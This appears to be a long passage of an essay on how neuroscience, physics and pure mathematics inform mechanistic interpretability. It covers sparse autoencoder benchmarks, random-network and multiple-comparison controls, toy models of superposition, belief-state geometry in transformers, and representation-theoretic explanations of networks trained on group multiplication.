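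For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it. For attention layers in the middle of the network, the remaining layers made up about 70% of the loss, so removing one that directly added 10 points to a token's score would lower that score by only about 3. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer whose contribution grew, and part from late MLPs that normally push down the leading token's score and now pushed it down less.

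Brains and neural networks can both compensate for damage. Much of a brain's recovery from a lesion takes days or months, as connections change, so a neuroscientist can partly avoid it by testing soon after the damage. Testing early doesn't help with a network, because its weights stay fixed and the compensation happens within a single run. The researcher has to look at what the later layers do after the ablation, or compare the ablation's direct effect with its total effect.

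Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair varied widely in size between prompts and sometimes more than compensated for the missing head. The neuroscientist's habit of collecting many trials is therefore useful here, as long as each trial uses a different prompt.

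### Sparse coding, from photographs to language models

Sparse coding, the source of sparse autoencoders, is the clearest example of a method that interpretability took from neuroscience. Bruno Olshausen and David Field ran the image experiments behind it in 1996, and the dictionary they learned consisted of short edges at various angles. Olshausen also co-authored a 2021 paper that used a learned dictionary to interpret a transformer, two years before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models.

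Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with recordings from real cells, but nobody has an independent list of the features in a large language model. The biological reasons for sparsity may not apply either, because spikes use an animal's energy, while an ordinary matrix multiplication takes as much computation for a zero as for any other number. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) consider sparsity plausible for language, since most concepts appear rarely. They are less sure about chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A resemblance to the brain is a good reason to try a method on a network, but the evidence that the method works has to come from the network.

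In early 2025, several teams looked for that evidence by comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They reasoned that if dictionary entries match real concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should perform well on difficult data.

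To make the comparison fair, "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" simulates a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then sees the test data. It compares this practitioner's results with and without sparse-autoencoder classifiers among the options. With plenty of good training data, the practitioner picked one of these classifiers for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Including them also gave no average gain when training examples were few or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, plain logistic regression did better on average than the sparse-autoencoder classifiers when some labels were wrong or when the test examples differed from the training ones.

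A test of the same kind helped turn Google DeepMind's team away from sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and ordinary linear probes did better than the sparse autoencoders and took little compute.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering. A language model scored each steered reply from 0 to 2 on expressing the intended concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent reply that ignored the concept got zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further). Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive. They were also worse at detecting concepts than a vector computed as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

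The concepts in this test came from automatic labels for the autoencoders' own features, so a wrong label could make a useful feature look useless. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to select and label features, which then steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of finetuning. This suggests that AxBench underrated the autoencoders' features. But supervision requires someone to supply examples, and part of the appeal of autoencoders was that they could find concepts without them.

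Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the classification tests in particular. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make classifiers generalise better, because a task may depend on many concepts. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the classification result was one of several disappointments, and that a gap in performance suggested the dictionaries had missed the right concepts. Another participant compared sparse autoencoders to clustering, which is a reasonable way to get ideas about what a model is doing but not to discover its true features. Neuroscientists already treat many exploratory analyses as a source of ideas and follow them with an experiment.

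### Random networks and dead salmon

Heap and colleagues added a control that many earlier studies had left out. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and others on copies of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then had to use the label to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

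In the largest model, labels for the random copies did about as well as labels for the trained network. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Another control used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared in the input. Labels then performed at about chance, so the test could at least detect a complete lack of structure.

These results make sense because a word stays recognisable as it passes through a random network. The word "Tuesday" enters as the same vector each time, and although random layers change that vector, an autoencoder can still find a feature for "Tuesday", and the label will be correct. The random copies lacked abstraction, which the usual score didn't measure. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in the random copies mostly responded to only one or a few.

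Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose features they knew. They combined 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four types captured about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

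The team also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, each dictionary direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, so the directions weren't entirely random. High scores clearly don't prove that a dictionary is sound, but that version is weaker evidence that training a dictionary achieves nothing.

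*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) connects such results to a famous 2009 brain-imaging study, in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain locations that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, to show that this can produce false positives. The study's only figure showed the uncorrected result, and according to *Go Figure* (2025), this led many readers to misunderstand the message, although the text repeated it clearly.

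The same arithmetic applies to a large dictionary. Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 10,000 features activates differently on positive and negative film reviews, and none of them does. At the 0.05 level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so about 500 features will appear to track sentiment. Suppose instead that 100 of the features do track sentiment and the test detects 80 of them. The other 9,900 will produce about 495 false positives, so about 86% of the 575 features that pass the test will be spurious.

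The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each feature's p-value must then be no higher than 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, which limits the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. But many of the 80 real features may also miss this threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported features, which suits a search for candidates that the researcher will test again.

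A correction for multiple comparisons removes results that are due to luck, but not real correlations with uninteresting causes. Even in a random network, a feature that responds to the word "awful" will be more active on negative reviews, and with enough reviews the correlation will pass any significance threshold. To catch this, the researcher has to repeat the analysis on networks with random weights.

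| Why a feature seems to track sentiment | Correction for 10,000 tests | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| It matched these particular reviews by luck | Removes nearly all such features | Removes them only if it allows for the number of features |
| It responds to words such as "awful", as a feature in a random network would | Leaves them in | Removes them |
| The trained network computes sentiment but never uses it | Leaves them in | Leaves them in |

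The third row needs ablation or steering.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes three trials of the random-network control. In the first, the researchers trained probes for sentiment in film reviews on BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. In the second trial, which used parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, only the probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

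In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained vector that Pythia-160m uses for each token and randomised only the layers above. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end the difference between the two was far too large to be due to chance. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its token vectors contained. If the researchers had also randomised the token vectors, they couldn't have separated what the layers had learned from what the vectors already contained.

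A result can be true even if random networks produce a similar one. BERT's early layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the tokens. Comparing BERT with a random network shows how much the trained layers added.

Random networks also need care when there are many features. The p-value for a single comparison is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. To reach the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 features, the researcher would need almost 200,000 of them. Brain-imaging researchers have a standard answer to this kind of problem. They would record only the best score among all the features in each random network, and accept a feature of the trained network if it beat at least 96 of those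 100 best scores. This is a case in which a neuroscientist's training could save an interpretability team a great deal of computing.

### What people from neuroscience report

Thomas Fel did a PhD on vision models under Thomas Serre, a visual neuroscientist, and in 2026 left a research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute for Goodfire. Fel told Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, that dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse coding, is "exactly the same" in neuroscience and in interpretability. Fel spent three months using it to examine the concepts inside a leading vision model, and also studied what each version of the method assumes about a network's geometry. This is good first-hand evidence that a mathematical tool carried over, but weaker evidence about the value of neuroscience training, because Fel developed the connection with Demba Ba, a professor of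 electrical engineering.

Adam Shai worked for more than a decade towards a professorship in experimental neuroscience before moving to AI safety full time, and has since studied how transformers represent belief states. A year after the move, Shai described it as emotionally difficult, because being a neuroscientist had become part of Shai's identity and it was unclear whether the new career would bring success or enough income for a family. Shai still wished the move had come earlier, as Nanda had suggested. Another former neuroscientist, who made the change in 2015, remembered how hard it was to explain to other people. These accounts describe the difficulty of leaving, which may keep some capable people from applying at all, but they do not cover which laboratory skills proved useful.

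Many neuroscientists don't want to move into interpretability. In 2026 Olah gave a keynote by video at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon with 1,366 attendees, and asked the audience to help understand language models. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah argued that language models have neurons too, and that if researchers can't understand a system so much easier to study, they probably can't understand the brain either.

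The attendee largely agreed with both points but thought Olah had misjudged the audience. Ten years earlier, someone curious about intelligence in general might well have chosen neuroscience. Many of those people have since moved to AI, where there is more money, and those who remain mostly want to understand animals and brains. The audience applauded a hostile question, and some attendees posted jokes about the talk in the conference chat. This is one person's impression of one evening, but it suggests that neuroscientists who apply to interpretability teams are unusual in wanting to leave their field.

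## Building simplified models: coming from physics

Physicists often replace a complicated system with a simpler one they can solve, whereas neuroscientists have to study the brains that exist. A well-known example is the Ising model, which helps explain why iron stops being magnetic above a certain temperature. The model leaves out nearly everything about real iron. Each atom is an arrow that points up or down and tends to line up with its nearest neighbours, while heat flips arrows at random. In two or three dimensions, these rules are enough to make the magnetism disappear at a critical temperature.

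Physicists call this a phase change, meaning that the system starts to behave differently when some variable, here the temperature, passes a particular value. They track it with an order parameter, a number that distinguishes the two phases, such as the strength of the magnetism. In a first-order change, the system jumps from one state to another, as water does when it boils. In a continuous change, as in iron, the order parameter moves gradually, but its curve has a kink at the critical point. A phase diagram shows which phase occurs at which values of the variables.

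The same procedure works on neural networks. A researcher looks for the smallest network that still shows the phenomenon, identifies the variables that control it, calculates where the behaviour should change, and then trains networks to check the calculation.

### A toy model of superposition

The best-known example in interpretability is by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers already suspected that networks use superposition, but nobody had clearly demonstrated it. The team built a very small network that has to squeeze a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers and then rebuild the list:

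h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with one column per feature, and each column is the direction in which the network stores that feature. The bias b is a constant added to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The team generated the data itself. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

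Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With it, the result depends on sparsity. When features were nearly always present, a network with five features and two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that share space interfere only when they are present together, so rare features can share it with less interference.

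### Working out the smallest case

The smallest version has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present independently with probability p. When a feature is present, its value is uniform between 0 and 1.

The network could store one feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the other, p/2. The square of a uniform number averages 1/3, so the expected squared error is

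p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, it could store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are correct, because the ReLU turns the negative value into zero. If the features are 0.7 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6. There are two such errors, and both features are present with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

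Sharing therefore gives a lower loss than storing one feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and about 0.031 with one feature stored. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.27 with sharing and less than 0.10 with one feature stored.

If the second feature has importance I < 1, the same reasoning gives p < 4I/(2 + 5I). For a feature a tenth as important as the first, the limit is 0.16. This formula gives one boundary of a phase diagram, between the region where the network ignores the less important feature and the region where it stores that feature in superposition.

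These calculations compare particular fixed solutions, not all solutions. A small positive bias, for example, lowers the loss from sharing, because it raises outputs that would be too low when both features are present. A trained network could therefore switch at a somewhat different value of p.

Elhage and colleagues calculated a similar diagram from fixed solutions and checked it by experiment. They varied the sparsity and the second feature's importance, trained ten networks at each setting, and discarded the one with the highest loss. The trained networks showed the same sharp change as the calculation. The calculated change is first-order because the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best solution jumps from one to the other.

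Larger versions produced more elaborate shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network arranged features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity, and at other settings it formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Physics helps explain these shapes because, under some simplifying assumptions, the interference term in the loss takes the form of the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues also noticed that one of their graphs resembled the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which a material's electrical resistance plateaus at certain values. That resemblance doesn't explain anything yet, because no shared equation connects the two.

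Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of the geometry was "too elegant to be true" and partly a peculiarity of their model. But the model is useful for testing methods, because researchers know which features it stores and how. For example, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes a way to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms and first tries it on this toy model, where the correct split is one mechanism per column of W.

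### Predicting a fractal

Elhage and colleagues found most of their shapes first and explained them afterwards, whereas Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated a shape before looking for it. They used computational mechanics, which *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) describes as a sub-field of physics about predicting random processes. As the previous section noted, Shai is a former neuroscientist, so their paper is better evidence for the methods of physics than for training in physics.

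The theory concerns hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produce a token at each step. One example repeatedly produces a 0, a 1, and then a random digit. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know the position in the cycle, but can work out a probability for each position. Those probabilities are called a belief state.

Suppose the first digit is a 1. The fixed 1 always produces it, and the random digit does so half the time, so the odds are two to one that it was the fixed 1. The observer should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that a random digit comes next, and with probability 1/3 that a 0 does. If another 1 appears, only the first possibility is left and the observer knows the position exactly. In general, the belief state η changes when token x arrives according to

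η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where T(x) contains the probabilities of producing x while moving between each pair of hidden states. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

When a process has three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. For a process called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3's tokens. They used linear regression to look for belief states in its 64-dimensional residual stream and found a plane on which the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

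A regression can produce a pattern that isn't there, so the team ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training and was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states between inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

But in Mess3, an observer's belief state can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, so a transformer that computed only those probabilities would produce the fractal too. In other processes, different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. In the three-digit cycle, which repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, an observer who has seen 0 then 1 knows that the random digit is next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 1 then 0, because the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is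 next. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and has a three in four chance of being 1 in the second.

Shai and colleagues therefore tested a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations in the transformer, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. The geometry appeared only when the team combined all the layers. The theory allows for this, since the last layer needs to keep only what the next prediction requires.

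*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extended the theory to what happens inside the network. The equation above updates beliefs one token at a time, but attention processes earlier tokens in parallel. Accounting for this difference gave predictions about attention patterns and a different fractal in the intermediate activations.

### From toy data to ordinary text

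These transformers were small and trained only on artificial data. Ziming Liu, who did a PhD under the physicist Max Tegmark, recommends moving from a toy model to a real one in small steps. A toy model in physics has to explain data from nature, but AI researchers can simplify the network, the data or both. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Liu counts every combination of simple or complex network and simple or complex data as a toy model, except a complex network on complex data. Researchers have now looked for belief states in all four combinations.

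In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the data simple but used six open language models. They prompted the models with 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model, written as strings of letters such as F, Q and V. After enough of the sequence, a linear probe could recover the belief states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across the models and 40 processes. The team then replaced the part of the activations that represented the belief state. Inserting the correct belief left predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The team had chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models track beliefs in general.

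*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) did the reverse, with a small network and more realistic data. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions, each representing a hidden state in a ring. At each token the state had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. The best probe for the ideal observer's beliefs had an R² of only 0.49. It identified the current state 58% of the time, against 76% for an observer who knew the whole process. A control transformer, trained on text in which the state jumped anywhere on the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the states rather than from knowing how they followed each other.

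In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. Nobody knows what the hidden states of English are, so Levinson searched for groups of sparse-autoencoder features whose activations fitted a triangle or a similar shape. In five of the 13 promising groups, the whole group predicted the next token better than its best single feature did. Only one of the five also did well in a steering test. It seemed to represent grammatical person, but an evaluator couldn't reliably recognise one of its three corners. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

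The evidence is strong when the data are simple, even in fairly large models, and becomes much weaker as the data approach ordinary language. This may be partly because researchers can't measure beliefs accurately without knowing the right answer. But these studies don't yet show that belief states explain much of what a language model does with English.

### A prediction tested in large language models

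The superposition model has led to a prediction that researchers could test directly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used it to ask why larger language models make better predictions. They varied the model's width, m, which is the number of dimensions available to store features.

In this version of the toy model, some features appear more often than others. If the network stores only the most common ones, its loss comes from the features it leaves out, so the benefit of extra width depends on how common those are. If it stores all of them in superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. In a network of width m, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, because the overlap is one direction's coordinate along the other, and the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1. The loss should therefore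 fall in proportion to 1/m.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and found that the squared overlaps between the tokens' directions in the output matrix fell roughly as 1/m. To compare losses, they fitted the formula

L = C/m^α + L₀,

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the model's size. The toy model predicts that α will be 1, and the fitted value was 0.91 ± 0.04. This means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the part that depends on size, when the prediction was 50%.

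This is impressive for a model with no transformer layers, but other explanations could fit the same number. If the network stored only common features, and their frequencies fell as the inverse square of their rank, the loss would also fall roughly as 1/m. Liu and colleagues had evidence against this, since token frequencies fall more slowly, roughly as the inverse of rank, and nearly every token seems to have its own direction. Depth is harder to rule out because wider models usually have more layers too, and they acknowledge that the added layers may account for part of the improvement.

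### Where a physicist's habits mislead

The most obvious mistake is to assume that a toy result holds in large models. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda describes people who write detailed proposals about toy models but never include a step to check real ones, which he considers a crucial mistake. He also gives an example of a toy result that did carry over. Researchers found the repeated-sequence circuit in a tiny transformer, then looked for it in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda later found it in one with 70 billion. From the toy model, they knew what to look for, and each larger model was a separate test of whether the result held.

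A simplified model may show the same behaviour as the original for a different reason. Liu describes a student who noticed something strange in an image generator and reproduced it with a tiny network and two-dimensional data. Nobody could tell whether the mechanism was the same. Liu suggested keeping the large network but training it on only ten images, so that it differed from the original in only one way.

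Physics can also lead people to expect that a few variables will be enough. In the talk *What does a good ML theory look like?* (2023), Liu illustrates the purpose of theory with an example in which ten million bits of observations are compressed into 100 bits, which are then used to predict ten million more. The superposition model comes close to this kind of compression when every feature is independent and equally important, but it becomes more complicated when features are related. Elhage and colleagues found that features that usually appear together tend to be represented at right angles, or side by side if there is no room, and sometimes merge into one. Features that never appear together tend to point in opposite directions. A theory of a real network might need to account for how thousands of features are related, and Elhage and colleagues said they were far from having such a theory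 even for their toy model.

A simplified model also can't reveal anything that its assumptions exclude. In the superposition model, every feature is a single number stored along a single direction. But some features in language models have other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Jerpelea found traces of a circle among the eight planted states too. At first the circle looked very clear, but only because the activations still carried information about the previous state, which was always a neighbour. After Jerpelea removed this effect, a circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variation between the states' average activations, and fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Someone who had learned about features only from the toy model might not have thought to look for a circle.

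The third mistake is to fit a smooth law to a long tail of special cases. Suppose a language model learns facts one at a time, starting with the most common. Each fact is either known or unknown, but the average error over millions of them can still fall along a smooth curve. That curve may predict very accurately how much a larger model will improve, but not whether that model will know how two particular drugs interact. Someone investigating a medical error involving those drugs would have to look at how the model handles them.

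*Physics of AI* (Liu, 2026) draws a related distinction between "physics-like" phenomena, which often don't depend on the data, and "biology-like" ones, which often do. The overall statistics of a weight matrix are physics-like. Representations and algorithms, including the repeated-sequence circuit, are biology-like, and Liu places mechanistic interpretability closer to this second group. A physicist who joins an interpretability team may therefore spend much of their time on phenomena that are hard to describe with a general law.

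### Knowing where a simplified model applies

Physicists usually justify leaving details out of a model by using an effective theory, which describes a system with a few quantities under specified conditions. For example, engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe without following individual molecules, as long as the pipe is much wider than a molecule.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, developed a theory of this kind for large versions of the superposition model. Tracking every overlap among 10,000 features would be impractical, so they used a mean-field approximation, which replaces all the interference a feature receives with a single random noise term. They then calculated how many features the network should store.

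In a narrow network, some features get a direction and the others get almost nothing, even though all of them are equally common and important. As the width grows, the network stores more features, until at a critical width it stores them all. The order parameter is the fraction of features stored. It reaches 1 without a jump, so this phase change is continuous, whereas the two-feature case has a first-order one. If E features are present at a time on average, out of n, the critical width grows roughly as

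E log(n/E).

With 10,000 features, doubling E from 50 to 100 therefore raises the critical width by about 74%. The networks the team trained agreed well with the theory.

The result also limits the earlier prediction about language models, because loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width. Below it, extra width helps much less. To place a language model on this diagram, researchers would have to measure how many features it has and how many are present at a time, and nobody knows either number yet.

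Renormalisation is a more ambitious way to decide which details matter. Physicists average over the smallest parts of a system, describe the system at the larger scale, and repeat. Many details stop mattering along the way, which explains why very different materials can follow the same laws near a phase change, and why the Ising model can succeed while ignoring most of the properties of iron. Theorists have applied similar mathematics to very wide neural networks, treating each layer as one step of the process.

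If renormalisation worked on trained language models, it could show which parts of a toy model carry over. But it is hard to decide what to average, because a network's features have no obvious arrangement like that of neighbouring atoms in a magnet. In *What's the difference* (2026), Liu is optimistic that researchers can explain large-scale behaviour from small parts, since they can observe every weight and neuron. But Liu also asks how to define intermediate levels such as circuits, and has no clue yet how to describe the connections between levels.

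There is some evidence that networks tend to learn simple representations. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 10. The transformers came to use about 10, even when they had room for all 242. When the team added dependencies between the processes, the transformers still began with separate representations, although this made their predictions worse, and only gradually added dimensions. If large language models do the same, a physicist's search for a few independent parts may be more reasonable than the complexity of language suggests.

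Liu answers people who doubt that small models matter by saying that a phenomenon can grow in larger models, shrink, or turn into something else. Critics focus on the phenomena that shrink, while Liu is betting on the others. This describes the research programme fairly, but a prediction that a phenomenon will turn into something else is hard to refute unless the researcher says in advance what it will become. The 1/m prediction was more useful because the measured exponent could have been very different from 1.

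### What physicists keep and what they unlearn

Adam Jermyn studied physics at Caltech and earned a doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge. According to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*, he then spent three years at the Flatiron Institute, where he worked on computational tools for stellar evolution and on convection and turbulence in stars. He moved into interpretability in 2022, first as an independent researcher, and joined Anthropic within about a year.

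Jermyn's old field depends on simplified models. No computer can simulate every turbulent eddy in a star over billions of years, so astronomers replace convection with a simplified average and check the results against real stars. This is good practice for deciding what a model can leave out. The work also provides a lot of programming experience, which many theorists lack. We can't tell from one successful career which of these helped, or whether Jermyn would have done just as well with different training.

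Liu has written more about what physicists need to change. One change is to accept that AI is at an earlier stage than physics. *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025) compares AI to astronomy in Tycho Brahe's time, when he recorded the positions of the planets decades before Newton explained their motion. Liu thinks it is too early to look for the equivalent of Newton's laws, and wants researchers to publish careful observations even when they don't form a complete story.

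Liu also believes that researchers leave their toy models too soon, often as soon as they get the result they wanted. This seems to contradict Nanda, who complains about people who never leave theirs, but the two may have met different people. Machine learning researchers who need a publishable result have a reason to hurry, while people who came to AI safety through theory may be too comfortable with elegant small cases. For an interpretability team, never leaving toy models is the worse mistake, because a theory can't support a claim about a real model until someone has tested it on one, whereas a toy model that nobody fully understands can still lead to a useful experiment.

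Liu agreed with a student that the methods of physics seemed to suit some problems in AI and not others, and worried about having made them sound compulsory. In *When should I use physics of AI?* (2026), Liu advises students to choose a problem first and then whatever method works on it. *Is AI Physical?* adds that physics is a culture as well as a set of methods, with its own standards and historical baggage. For example, a physicist may have learned to admire short explanations, but on an interpretability team, a longer explanation that correctly predicts the effect of an ablation is worth more.

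## Recovering an exact algorithm: coming from pure mathematics

Pure mathematicians tend to want an exact statement of what a network computes and a proof that the procedure works, whereas physicists are often satisfied when a simplified model predicts the right curve. The mathematicians' preference suits recovering an algorithm from a network's weights. Mathematical training also teaches them to work fluently with linear algebra, choose a convenient basis (a set of coordinates), and use symmetry to reduce many cases to one.

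The linear algebra used in interpretability doesn't require a doctorate. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith want newcomers to understand what a basis is and how to change it, that a matrix is a map between vector spaces, and that a vector space need not have a preferred basis. Mathematicians learn this last point early, but a programmer used to thinking of a vector as a list of numbers may expect every entry to mean something.

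### Rewriting attention as products of matrices

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put this way of thinking to use. Engineers usually describe an attention head with four learned matrices. W_Q and W_K turn each token's vector into a "query" and a "key", and the head gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the current query. W_V turns each vector into a "value", and W_O writes the blended values into the residual stream. If xᵢ is the vector at the current token and xⱼ the vector at an earlier one, the strength of the match is

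(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ,

apart from a scaling factor, and the head writes

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight on token j. The four matrices therefore matter only through two products. W_QᵀW_K determines where the head looks, and W_O W_V determines what it copies from there.

The entries of a value vector, like the coordinates of the residual stream, have no fixed meaning. Multiplying W_V by an invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse changes the entries but leaves W_O W_V the same. It does make sense to examine MLP neurons one at a time, because their activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so changing the basis would change what the network computes.

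The products can also make a head readable. In a transformer with one layer of attention and no MLPs, W_U(W_O W_V)W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token, where W_E holds the tokens' input vectors and W_U is the output matrix. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises the score of another. In a two-layer model, researchers worked out the circuit that continues repeated sequences by multiplying one head's matrices by another's.

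This exactness is limited because the head's output is a linear function of the tokens only when the attention weights are fixed, and those weights depend nonlinearly on the input. MLPs add another nonlinear step, so a full transformer does not reduce to a list of matrix products.

### Multiplying permutations with matrices

Small networks trained to multiply elements of a finite group are a good test of whether researchers can explain a network exactly. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an element that leaves the others unchanged, and an inverse for every element. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group called S₅, where combining two elements means doing one shuffle and then the other. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can check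 them all, and mathematicians know the group extremely well.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. Every finite group has finitely many of these, and all its other representations are built from them.

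Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). For rotations of a hexagon, for example, each matrix is a rotation by some angle θ and has trace 2 cos θ. If a is a turn of 60° and b a turn of 120°, the correct answer of 180° scores 2 cos 0° = 2, while a turn of 120° scores 2 cos 60° = 1. The algorithm works for any finite group, and the one researchers had already found in networks trained on modular addition is a special case of it.

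The evidence looked strong. The main network used two irreducible representations of S₅, the sign representation and the standard representation. The sign representation assigns 1 to a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The standard representation assigns each shuffle a 4 × 4 matrix.

- Traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%.
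- The input weights could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17. This is exactly enough for the sign and the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix.
- Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Random guessing would give about 4.8.

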